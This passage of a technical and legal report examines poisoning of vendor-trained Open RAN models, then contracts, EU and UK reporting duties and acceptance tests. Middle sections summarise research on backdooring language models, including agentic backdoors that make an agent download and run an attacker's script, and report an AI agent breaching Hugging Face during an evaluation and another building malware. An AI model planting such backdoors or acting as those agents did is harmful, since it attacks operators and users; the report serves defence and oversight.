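Other experiments assume that the attacker can change data on the controller itself. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) considers an attacker who can read and write the measurements that applications use. In one example, a state-linked group targets a power-saving rApp to force cells off. The paper describes such attacks as data poisoning, although the model is already trained. In *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025), a malicious xApp edits messages in a database that several xApps share, replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. The message looks unchanged to a person, but the program that checks it for signs of attack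 receives different characters.

| Experiment | When the attacker acts | Would a vendor that trains the model have this access? |
|---|---|---|
| Lacava and colleagues | During training, and again to produce the trigger | Yes for training; for the trigger, only if its software can alter live data |
| Uddin and colleagues | During training, and again to produce the trigger | Yes for training; for the trigger, only if its software can alter live data |
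| *Rogue Cell* | After training | No, unless it also runs cells |
| *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* | After training | Only if the operator gives its application write access |
| *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* | After training | Only if its xApp can write to the shared database |

Write access to the controller's shared database matters even when a backdoor is planted during training. A vendor with two xApps on the same controller could hide the backdoor in one and use the other to write the trigger into the database.

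The earlier Open RAN experiments that Lacava and colleagues review also mostly concern models that have already been trained. In 2023, researchers showed that a malicious xApp could redirect traffic and tamper with data because base stations, controllers and xApps did not authenticate one another. In 2024, another group used small changes to inputs to attack a model that manages phones' connections, and found that sturdier training partly protected it. In newer work, researchers have attacked the training process itself, run the resulting model on a controller, and tested a defence that doesn't require the operator to see inside the vendor's model.

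### From the emulator to a live network

None of these experiments poisoned a model in an operator's live network. Lacava and colleagues point out that any loss of performance there would affect real subscribers. Researchers also have little data. Mayhoub and colleagues list data scarcity among the main challenges for Open RAN applications, and both backdoor experiments used recordings from Colosseum.

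Some research on network attacks uses no network data. In *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026) discuss poisoning in Open RAN but run their tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images of animals and vehicles. They chose it so that the results could be compared with earlier research. They poisoned between 5% and 40% of the images and treated 20% as a realistic level. For the energy-saving rApp, 20% would be 672,000 records.

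One defence divides the training data into 15 parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their outputs by vote. A poisoned picture can then affect only one model. With 20% of the data poisoned, accuracy stayed above 80%.

The same defence could fail on the load records because each cell-hour has only 40, so each of the 15 models would get two or three. Suppose the eight lowered records from the earlier example land in eight different parts, and all the other records are 24%. A model with one record of 2% and two of 24% predicts about 16.7%, and a model with one of each predicts 13%. The attacker would then win by 8 votes to 7, and the cell would be switched off.

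The emulator results probably overstate some risks. Phones in the Colosseum data were within 50 metres of their base station, and the live test had one phone and no other software to correct the xApp. A real vendor's cleaning code might also remove some of the poison. But a live network gives an attacker more cells to choose from and more measurements in which to hide a trigger. The 87% loss is good evidence that a poisoned model can take control of capacity away from the operator, but it can't be used to estimate how many customers a real attack would affect.

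### How little poison a language model needs

Operators also buy tools that use large language models, for example to route trouble tickets or write database queries. Developers train these models in two main stages: pretraining on huge amounts of general text, much of it from the web, and then fine-tuning on a much smaller set of examples to adapt the model. A vendor that adapts an existing model to an operator's tickets does only the fine-tuning and inherits whatever the model has already learned.

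Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each model's training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

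Training on 250 poisoned documents made models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 documents were not enough. The larger models' additional clean training text did not protect them, even though it reduced the 250 documents' share of the text from 0.0035% for the smallest models to 0.00016% for the largest.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The researchers trained a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a successful attack with only 90 poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set of 24,500. These were 2% of the set's 4,500 refusals, and one employee could write that many false examples in a day or two. The trigger worked more than 90% of the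 time, and the model almost never complied with harmful requests without it.

Gibberish is easy to notice, however, and Souly and colleagues did not show that their pretraining backdoors would survive the fine-tuning a commercial model goes through. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more dangerous backdoor would survive it. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on text that was 0.1% poison, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made an agent download a script from the attacker's website and run it.

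The trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which can occur in ordinary work, so the attacker didn't have to plant anything once the agent was in use. For 92.7% of the test requests, the largest model ran the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. It never did so on a standard set of harmless requests, and its scores on ordinary ability tests matched those of a clean model. An attacker could presumably target a particular operator by using that operator's name in the same way.

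The poison was mainly ordinary-looking prose, such as a software update note mentioning that a certain path calls for a certain command. Examples of an agent obeying the trigger were far less effective, at 3.2%. A vendor that searches its training data for suspicious conversations could therefore miss the more effective poison.

The number of documents still mattered. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents and a different trigger (a string of unusual characters), the command appeared for only 1.4% of requests in a single training run. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish may not be enough for a more complicated behaviour that has to survive later training.

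#### Larger models and later training

Researchers disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the file-path trigger's success rate rose from 13.1% in a 0.6-billion-parameter model to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend for an attack that uses false public comments to make a model favour one of two named things. After fine-tuning, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

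A difference between the two attacks may explain this. Fine-tuning changes how a model answers questions in general, so it can weaken a general preference, but it has little effect on a link between a rare path and a command if none of the fine-tuning examples contain that path. Operators therefore can't assume that fine-tuning a model on their own clean tickets will remove a backdoor.

#### When clean data makes the poison stronger

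Adding clean data can even activate a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for other users to the training data, the model gave German answers to 72% of questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

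Every poisoned example contains both a task (writing numbers) and a trigger (the name). Their explanation is that a model trained only on these examples tends to link the hidden behaviour to the task, so the behaviour doesn't show up in ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the same task without the behaviour, so only the name sets the poisoned examples apart.

The effect also appeared in a small image classifier. Clarke and colleagues trained it on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7", along with correctly labelled pictures of other digits. The classifier then mistook 9.8% of those other digits for a 7 when they had a patch. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without patches, the figure rose to 60.5%.

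A fault-finding model could be vulnerable in a similar way. Suppose a vendor buys a set of alarms in which every alarm from one firmware version is falsely labelled "harmless". A model trained on that set alone might learn little about the firmware. If the vendor then adds the operator's correctly labelled alarms from other versions, the model could learn to treat alarms from that firmware version as harmless. Testing the purchased set alone would not reveal the problem, so the vendor has to test the mixture it uses. Nobody has run this experiment on telecom alarms. Clarke and colleagues also found that the effect is strong only when the clean data closely resembles the poisoned data.

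### Attacks on shared models and data sets

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and data sets, and a telecom vendor may well start from a model it finds there. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems and reached some internal data sets and several of the credentials its services use.

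According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the intrusion at Hugging Face began with a malicious data set that ran the attacker's code by exploiting two weaknesses in the software that processes uploaded data. OpenAI said its own models carried out the attack during an evaluation for which it had deliberately reduced their safeguards. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agent had tampered with public models or data sets, so this was not a known case of poisoning. But it shows that a data set can be used to attack the computer that processes it, before any training starts. If a vendor opened such a file in its training environment, the intruder might be able to edit the load records stored there.

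In November 2026, attackers used Hugging Face to spread malware. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes five malicious models that the security firm malspark found, with 2,428 downloads between them. Two contained a program that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. The other three contained instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script whenever a user typed "What is". The attackers had put these instructions in a template stored alongside the model's parameters. The attack resembles a backdoor with a trigger, but it didn't require poisoning any training data, and someone who inspected the template could find the instructions.

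Another fake model contained code that steals passwords and keys, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The AI agent that built the model tested it on its own machine and, in doing so, published the attacker's credentials. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories the same day, and the security company JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

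These incidents show that attackers already target the sources vendors use for models and data. None is a documented case of a telecom vendor's poisoned training data changing how a live network behaved.

### Why a lack of reports proves little

A lack of public cases is limited evidence of safety because operators could not easily recognise one. The Hugging Face intruder left more than 17,000 recorded events over a weekend. By contrast, editing eight load records leaves one cell off for an hour a week, and an engineer who noticed would probably suspect a faulty counter or a bug. A backdoor causes no symptoms until someone triggers it.

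Operators also have limited means of checking models for tampering. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (2026) reports that vendors have no transparent, common standards for verifying models, which makes auditing them hard. Even if an operator proved that a vendor's model was poisoned, both companies would have commercial reasons not to disclose it unless a law or contract required them to.

Attackers have also had few vendor-trained models to poison. AT&T did not announce the first third-party rApp to optimise a live network until 2025, and few operators have adopted Open RAN from several suppliers. An attacker who wanted to disrupt a mobile network in 2025 would have had several easier ways to get in.

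The lack of public reports is some evidence that poisoned models have not been causing large, repeated outages. Operators would have had to explain such outages to subscribers and regulators, and investigators would have had a reason to examine the training data. Small, targeted changes would not attract this attention, so they could have gone unreported.

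## Putting the division into contracts and meeting the law

A contract can settle which company does a task and which pays if it goes wrong, but it can't release the operator from its duties to regulators and subscribers, or the vendor from the duties that apply directly to software makers. For example, the law may require both companies to report a poisoned model.

### What the operator cannot hand over

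British law is the most explicit about this. The *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021* places security duties on operators, and *The Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022* list measures they must take. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026) gives large and medium-sized operators detailed guidance. Under the Code, operators are "ultimately responsible for the security of their networks and cannot outsource this responsibility". Operators may depart from the Code, but Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, can ask them why, and courts must take the Code into account.

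The 2022 regulations also require operators to bind each supplier by contract to look for and disclose risks that its product creates, let the operator monitor what it does in relation to the network, and help resolve incidents. The Code requires a supplier to report a relevant security incident within 48 hours of becoming aware of it, and to find and report the root cause within 30 days. The 48-hour rule also applies to incidents in the supplier's development network, so it covers an intruder in a vendor's training environment.

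These terms have applied to new contracts since March 2024 for operators with at least £1 billion in relevant turnover, and since March 2025 for those with at least £50 million. They must be in every contract, including older ones, by 31 March 2027.

The Code also affects where to train the model. The department considers sharing data from the operational network unnecessary in most cases, and recommends that operators keep data under their own control whenever possible. An operator that sends a vendor 84,000 load records a week should therefore be able to explain why the vendor can't work inside the operator's environment.

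In the EU, telecoms operators fall under NIS2, *Directive (EU) 2022/2555*. Member states apply it through their own laws, so details vary. The minimum measures include supply-chain security, which covers an operator's relationships with its direct suppliers, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman. Van 't Schip, a researcher at Radboud University, calls these provisions a missed opportunity that reflects a limited understanding of supply chains. One possible difficulty is that the rApp vendor's cloud provider and the maker of its base model are not the operator's direct suppliers. The British regulations expressly include risks from a supplier's own contractors.

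Under NIS2, an operator must report any significant incident, meaning one that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. A software vendor usually takes on NIS2 obligations only through its contracts with customers, but a medium-sized or larger vendor that hosts the rApp as a cloud service may have NIS2 duties of its own.

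### What binds the vendor directly

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to companies that make software or connected devices and sell them in the EU, wherever they are based. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products since 11 September 2026. Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* adds that this duty covers products already on the market. The main security requirements apply from 11 December 2027, according to Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*. They include a software bill of materials, which lists the software's components but not the records used to train a model.

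The vendor's reporting deadlines resemble the operator's. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting gives 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a full notification. A final report is due within a month for a severe incident or, for an exploited vulnerability, within 14 days of a fix. A customer complaint can start the reporting period, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, so a vendor can't wait for its own staff to discover the problem.

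It is less clear whether poisoned training data counts as a severe incident. According to TechTarget, severe incidents include those that compromise sensitive data or introduce malicious code into a product, and eight lowered load records contain no code. However, the Act also covers incidents that could damage a product's ability to protect the integrity of important data or functions. An intrusion that can make an rApp switch off cells seems to meet that test, so it is safer for the vendor to report it. A vendor that only hosts its software may be outside the Act, which covers remote services mainly when they form part of a product.

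### When the AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act has rules on data poisoning, but they apply to an rApp only if it is "high-risk". Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system used to run a telecoms network is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the network operator is a company that its government has formally identified as critical. The Commission interprets a safety component as one that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure.

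The energy-saving rApp appears to fail the first condition. The European Commission gives predicting network load, optimising the network and managing trouble tickets as examples of uses without a direct safety function. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* therefore lists all three as outside the high-risk category.

An rApp could still arguably be a safety component, though. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted two months after the draft guidelines, amended the Act to exclude systems used only for purposes such as performance optimisation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. As SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains, a system that nobody designed for safety can therefore still be a safety component. For example, if an rApp overloads the only coverage cell near a hospital, someone may be unable to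 call an ambulance. The operator could answer that phones in many countries can make emergency calls over a competitor's network, and the draft guidelines do take backups into account. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The operator has the better argument if the rApp switches off only capacity cells, but its argument would be weaker if the rApp could also switch off coverage cells.

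A system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as radio equipment, that a third party must assess under EU product law. The 2026 amendment excludes products that require this assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

The duties for critical infrastructure begin on 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028. Systems already in service by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. Adding new weeks of load data probably isn't such a change, but replacing the table of averages with a neural network could be.

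For high-risk systems, Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data or pre-trained components. A system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements where the two overlap.

The company that puts a high-risk system on the market, called the provider, must also have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model, tool or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Since the 2026 amendment, breaching this duty can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A vendor that sells the rApp under its own name is the provider, so it needs this agreement with the maker of its base model. If the operator builds the vendor's model into its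 own system, the operator is the provider and the vendor is the supplier.

When buying the system, an operator can require compliance with the high-risk rules without telling vendors that its government has identified it as critical.

### Subscriber data

The hourly load of a busy cell is not personal data, but location histories and measurements from individual phones usually are. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), they remain personal data for the operator even when codes replace names, because the operator can reverse the codes. In September 2025, the Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. Farzanehfar and colleagues found that location data can single people out even when coded, so a vendor would be unwise to rely on the ruling for such data.

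The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which uses the data on the controller's behalf. When an operator orders a model for its own network, it is normally the controller and the vendor is the processor. The operator must have a lawful reason for the training, choose a vendor that offers sufficient guarantees, and report breaches to the data protection authority. The vendor also has direct duties to follow the operator's documented instructions, secure the data, obtain permission for subcontractors, and tell the operator about a breach without undue delay.

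The companies can't choose these roles just by naming them in a contract. If the vendor uses subscriber records to improve a product for other customers, it is using them for its own purpose and becomes a controller for that use. It then needs its own lawful basis and has duties to the subscribers, who have probably never heard of it.

The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 and the national laws that implement it separately protect the confidentiality of communications. Operators must erase or anonymise traffic data, such as who connected to whom and when, once they no longer need it to carry the communication, with limited exceptions such as billing. Only people acting under the operator's authority may handle the data, and only for listed purposes, which include traffic management. These rules may therefore prohibit an export of the data even when the contract satisfies the GDPR.

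In the United States, section 222 of the Communications Act protects customer proprietary network information, which includes the destination, location and amount of a customer's use of the service. A carrier may disclose information that identifies a customer only if the disclosure is made to provide the service, the customer approves, or an exception applies. It has more freedom with aggregate data that identify nobody. Carriers must report breaches of customer information to federal law enforcement within seven business days.

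The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has held carriers responsible for the duty regardless of their contracts. In 2024 it fined the largest US carriers nearly $200 million in total for sharing customers' locations, and said they had tried to leave obtaining consent to the companies receiving the data. Appeals courts disagreed in 2025 about whether the FCC could impose such fines without a jury trial.

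### The contract, clause by clause

According to Clifford Chance's *Amended telecoms security requirements* (2022), the British government declined to issue model security clauses because supplier contracts vary so much, even though many companies had warned that renegotiating with large multinational suppliers would be difficult. The Code requires a documented division of responsibilities, so the chart showing who does each task for the rApp can go into the contract as a schedule.

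#### Use, reuse and deletion

The operator wants the vendor to use its records only for this rApp. The vendor will object that it also needs them to investigate faults and improve the product. They can agree on a closed list of purposes, such as training, testing and support for the named rApp, with improvements limited to load data from busy cells. The contract should define "data" to include whatever the vendor derives from the records, such as cleaned copies, labels and model parameters. Otherwise, the vendor could delete the export and keep everything derived from it.

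Reuse of an operator's data for other customers needs its own clause, because the operator doesn't want its data to train a competitor's model and the vendor can't realistically start from scratch for each customer. If the model has a shared part and a part for each customer, the contract can let the vendor train the shared part on agreed load data but never on subscriber records. The vendor may object that it can't remove one operator's contribution from a shared model after the contract ends. A realistic clause bans further training on the operator's data from that date and requires the vendor to leave that data out the next time it trains the shared part from scratch.

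The operator wants the vendor to delete each record after 40 weeks and prove that it has done so. The vendor will point out that backups take longer to expire and that it may need the records to defend itself if a cell fails. This objection is fair, but the operator can meet it by keeping an identical copy of each export. The vendor then deletes its own copy, lets backups expire within, say, 90 days, and keeps only a log of the changes it made and a digital fingerprint of each file. The fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents, lets the two companies confirm later that they are discussing the same file.

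A signed certificate is weak proof of deletion because the person who signs it may not know about every copy. The Code calls for both audits and tests. The vendor could supply deletion logs for each storage system, and the operator could occasionally ask the vendor to try to restore a deleted file while the operator's staff watch.

#### Subcontractors and location

The operator wants to approve every company that can reach its data. A vendor with 30 customers can't let each of them veto its choice of cloud provider, and a large cloud provider won't rewrite its terms for a small vendor. The GDPR allows a general permission for subcontractors as long as the controller, here the operator, can object to changes. The contract could therefore list the current subcontractors and give the operator 30 days to object to a new one. If the companies can't agree, the operator may stop sending data and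 leave without a penalty. The vendor remains responsible for its subcontractors' work.

A rule about where the vendor stores data should also cover remote access, since an engineer on another continent may be able to open the files. Under the GDPR, such access can count as a transfer abroad and need extra safeguards. British operators must check that only appropriate employees in appropriate locations can see their data. The vendor may say that it needs engineers in several time zones to provide support at night. Those engineers could work with synthetic records and, when they need real ones, log in to a monitored workspace from countries named in the contract.

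#### Provenance records and audits

A provenance record shows where the data and the model came from and what people did to them. The operator wants one for every version of the model so that it can trace a wrong prediction to its cause. The vendor fears that a full record would reveal its methods or the names of other customers. It can instead deliver a summary with each version that lists the fingerprints of the data and code, the source of any base model, and the number of data records it changed for each cell. The vendor keeps the full record for an agreed period, perhaps three years, and an independent examiner may open it after an incident.

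Audits raise a similar problem, because a small vendor could spend much of the year receiving inspectors, each of whom might see another customer's information. An independent report shared by all customers would reduce the work. The operator would still need its own audit rights, because the GDPR requires processors to allow audits, and British operators must obtain their suppliers' support for audits and tests of the operators' networks. The parties could agree on one shared report a year, with an on-site visit if the report reveals a serious failing or an incident occurs. The operator would pay for the visit unless it uncovered a breach of contract.

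#### Notice of incidents and model changes

An operator needs to hear about an incident early, but the vendor would rather wait until it knows what happened, because a false alarm could harm its reputation. The contract can therefore require two messages. The first, due within 24 hours, states only what the vendor suspects and which models and data the incident may affect. Neither side may treat this provisional message as an admission of fault. The second message, due within 72 hours, adds the evidence collected so far. The vendor must also preserve its logs from the moment it suspects an incident.

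If the vendor retrains the model every week, approving every change would mean 52 approvals a year, so the contract can separate routine retraining from other changes. When the only change is a new week of data, the vendor sends the provenance summary with the new version. A new data source, base model, cleaning rule or cloud provider requires 30 days' notice and the operator's consent. The vendor can make urgent security fixes at once but must explain them the next day.

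#### Liability caps

Software vendors often limit their total liability to one year's fees. Suppose the operator pays €200,000 a year, and a poisoned model costs it €900,000 in repairs, investigation and refunds to subscribers. The cap leaves the operator with €700,000 of the loss. The vendor can reasonably object to unlimited liability, since a large claim could bankrupt it and the operator would then recover little. A separate cap for security failures, set at five years' fees and backed by insurance, would be €1 million and cover the whole loss in this example. The vendor should accept unlimited liability for deliberate misuse of the data, because such misuse is within its control.

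The contract should also list the costs the operator can recover. Many contracts exclude "indirect loss", and the companies could spend years arguing over whether that term covers refunds to subscribers.

A liability cap in the contract between the operator and vendor doesn't limit what subscribers can claim. Under the GDPR, a person harmed by a breach can claim full compensation from any controller or processor responsible for it, and the company that pays can then recover a share from the other. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software and AI as products and covers those that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim from the maker of defective software for injury, damage to private property or the loss of private data, and no contract can exclude these claims. The directive doesn't cover the operator's own business losses, so the contract and national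 law still determine how the operator and vendor share them.

#### Exit

When the contract ends, the operator wants its cells to go on running without the vendor, while the vendor wants to keep its code. British operators must have a written plan for changing suppliers and the right to end the contract without penalty if a supplier doesn't fix security failings within a reasonable time.

In the simplest version of the rApp, the operator needs only the table of 84,000 predictions and the 20% rule. For a more complex model, the vendor could let the operator run the last accepted version for another 12 months while it finds a replacement. The vendor can also deposit the code with a neutral third party, which releases it only if the vendor goes bankrupt or ends support. The operator should test this arrangement once during the contract, because the deposit is useless if a key file is missing.

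### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose an EU operator's vendor trains the energy-saving model in a rented cloud, and its contract with the operator has the 24-hour notice clause. An intruder with a stolen account lowers the values in eight records for each of 80 capacity cells, 640 records in total. At 3 a.m. on a Tuesday, the rApp switches off all 80 cells, which overloads the 20 coverage cells beneath them. The operator's night staff switch the cells back on by 3.40 a.m. and suspect a bug.

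At 9 a.m., the operator asks the vendor for its access logs. The vendor finds the intruder's changes at 10 a.m. and tells the operator at 2 p.m. A 40-minute overload at night might not be a significant incident under NIS2, but an intruder who could cause the same overload at noon could severely disrupt service. If each company counts from when it learned of the intruder, their deadlines are as follows.

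| Latest time | Who reports | To whom | Under which rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, 10 a.m. | Vendor | The operator, which already knows | Contract, 24 hours |
| Wednesday, 10 a.m. | Vendor | ENISA and a national incident response team, through one platform | Cyber Resilience Act, early warning |
| Wednesday, 2 p.m. | Operator | National incident response team or cybersecurity authority | NIS2, early warning |
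| Friday, 10 a.m. | Vendor | The same platform | Cyber Resilience Act, full notification |
| Friday, 2 p.m. | Operator | The same team or authority | NIS2, fuller notification |
| Friday, 2 p.m. | Operator | Data protection authority, if the incident affected personal data and puts people at risk | GDPR, 72 hours |
| One month after each full notification | Operator and vendor, separately | The bodies they notified | NIS2 and Cyber Resilience Act, final reports |

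A cautious operator would count from 3 a.m., because a regulator might decide that the overload was significant in itself. The early warning would then be due at 3 a.m. on Wednesday. The operator also has to find out whether the intruder saw personal data, which could include the load of a rural cell that serves one household. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR reporting deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches, so companies should check the current rule before writing it into a contract.

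The vendor must also inform other affected customers. If the intruder's account also had access to their records, several operators may have to send their own early warnings, and each will need facts that only the vendor has.

A British operator would have to inform Ofcom as soon as reasonably practicable if the incident had a significant effect on its network or put someone in a position to cause such an effect. Ofcom proposed stricter deadlines in 2026, under which operators would report urgent incidents within three hours and submit a follow-up report within 72 hours, according to Conventus Law's *UK revised telecoms security guidance*. In Ofcom's proposed *72 hour incident reporting form*, the operator would explain how it discovered the compromise and give a timeline of events. A vendor could comply with the Code's 48-hour rule and still leave the operator only a day to complete its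 part of the report.

If the vendor's cleaning code filled blanks with zeros, there was no intruder and the vendor probably has no severe incident to report. The operator may still have to report the overload, because NIS2 also covers serious accidental disruption.

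## Checking the model and its data before accepting them

A contract can entitle the operator to provenance records and tests, but someone has to compare those records with the data and the model before the rApp goes live. This work starts before the vendor receives anything, because the operator can't show that a record has changed unless it kept the original.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) covers a similar position in its guidance on AI supply chains: an organisation outsources a whole AI system and supplies only the training data. It warns that pre-trained models and third-party data sets can bring in an existing compromise. An operator whose vendor trains the energy-saving rApp can run its checks in this order:

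| Step | What a pass establishes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Seal a copy of the export and record its hashes | Both companies can identify exactly what the operator sent | The figures may have been false before export |
| 2. Compare the returned training set with the sealed copy | Every difference has a logged reason | A reason may be false, or the vendor may have trained on another set |
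| 3. Verify the package's signature | The package came from whoever holds the vendor's key, and nobody has altered it since | Anything that was wrong when the vendor signed |
| 4. Read the SBOM and scan the package | It contains no component with a known flaw and no known malware | New flaws, and altered parameters |
| 5. Test on data the vendor never saw | The model is accurate overall | A few wrong predictions, or a backdoor |
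| 6. Retrain on the sealed data, where possible | The delivered model follows from the data and the approved cleaning rules | The figures may have been false before export |
| 7. Run the rApp on a test bed | It works with the platform and requests only permitted changes | Situations that the trial left out |

### The sealed copy and the record of changes

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from the contents of a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a code of 64 characters for a file of any size. If someone changes one load value from 24% to 2%, the code will be completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. The operator calculates the hash of its 67-megabyte export, puts a copy of the export in storage that nobody can overwrite, and signs and dates the hash together with the vendor. Without the vendor's signature,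 the vendor could later claim that the operator had edited its own copy.

A single hash of all 3.36 million records shows that something changed but not where. If the operator also computes one hash for each cell-hour, a mismatch narrows the search to that cell-hour's 40 records. The 84,000 hashes take up about 2.7 megabytes.

A hash can't reveal data that was poisoned before the operator hashed it. If a hacked base station reported false loads, the operator's hash was computed from those false loads. A hash also can't distinguish an attack from legitimate cleaning, because both change it. If a vendor correctly drops one blank record, the hash of the training set it returns won't match.

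The vendor has to return the training set with a record of every transformation: which records changed, the old and new values, the rule that applied, the version of the code and the account that ran it. ETSI's *Traceability of AI Models* (2024) treats the traceability of data and of the processing pipeline as separate needs, and the operator needs both. The operator applies the listed changes to its sealed copy of the original data, and the result should have the same hash as the returned set.

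If an intruder lowered eight records and the changes aren't in the log, this comparison exposes them. If the log lists the reason as "counter fault", the hashes match, and someone has to check the operator's own alarms for a fault on those eight nights. That check is impractical for 33,600 changed records, but the operator can sort the changes by their effect and start with those that moved a cell-hour's average across the 20% threshold.

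A dishonest employee could still train on one data set and return another. The hashes would match, because they only link the export to the returned set. Confirming that the returned set produced the model requires retraining or a trustworthy witness to the original training.

### The signature, the SBOM and the scans

The vendor signs the package with a private key, and the SMO verifies the signature with the matching public key. This stops an outsider from swapping the package in transit, but verification won't detect a model that was poisoned before the vendor signed it. The operator should also check what the signature covers. If the rApp downloads a newly trained model every week, the signature on the original package doesn't cover the new file, so each model needs its own signature.

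The SBOM is most useful after delivery. When someone discovers a flaw in a software library, the operator can search its SBOMs and find the affected applications within minutes. The O-RAN ALLIANCE requires a signed SBOM with every software delivery, in line with the minimum contents set by the US agency NTIA: the supplier, name, version and identifiers of each component, how the components depend on one another, and who wrote the SBOM and when. This minimum doesn't include a description of training data. The two main SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and data sets. The operator can ask the vendor to fill them in, which matters most when the vendor started from someone else's base model.

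Ericsson's *Securing an Open AI-Driven Mobile Network*, which describes the company's practice with AT&T, gives a sensible standard for scans. The vendor tests first and documents any problem it can't fix. The operator then scans the containers (the bundles in which software arrives) and the compiled programs, and expects the release notes to list every problem it finds. The operator sends any undocumented problem back to the vendor for a patch. Such a problem may also mean that the vendor doesn't know what is in its product.

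Model files need their own scan before anyone opens them. Some formats, such as Python's pickle, can run code as soon as a program loads the file, while others, such as safetensors, store only numbers and descriptions. An operator can refuse formats that can run code. It should also read any templates and settings stored beside the parameters, since attackers on Hugging Face hid instructions there. But no scan will flag a poisoned parameter, because its value looks like any other number.

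### Tests on data the vendor never saw

The operator can withhold some weeks of loads from the export and compare the model's predictions with the withheld data. This is a good way to test whether the model works, but it can easily miss a small, targeted change because the normal variation in real loads can hide it.

Suppose the operator withheld eight weeks of data, and loads for a given cell-hour vary from week to week with a standard deviation of six percentage points. Each prediction based on unaltered data is an average of 40 records, and the operator compares it with the average of the eight withheld records. Chance alone gives the gap between the two averages a standard deviation of √(36/40 + 36/8), or about 2.3 points. The eight lowered records add a gap of 4.4 points to one cell-hour. If the variation follows a normal distribution, about 2,400 of the other, unaltered cell-hours will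 show a gap at least that large in the same direction.

#### The limit of sampling

Even a perfect test of each prediction can miss the fault if the operator tests only a sample. With one wrong cell-hour in 84,000, a single random test misses it with probability 1 − 1/84,000. The probability that 10,000 independent tests all miss it is

(1 − 1/84,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.89, or 89%.

If a fault appears in only one of 84,000 cell-hours, an operator that picks cell-hours at random needs about 250,000 tests for a 95% chance of finding it. This number is the solution for n in (1 − 1/84,000)^n = 0.05. It is about three times the number of cell-hours because random picks can repeat. If the operator never tests the same cell-hour twice, it needs 79,800 tests for the same chance, and 10,000 tests would still miss the fault 88% of the time.

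Random sampling detects widespread faults far more reliably than isolated ones. If an intruder has altered the predictions for 80 cell-hours, a set of 10,000 random tests will miss all of them only about once in 14,000 attempts. A clean sample is therefore good evidence that the model isn't broadly corrupted, but almost no evidence about a particular cell on a given night.

#### Testing everything, or retraining

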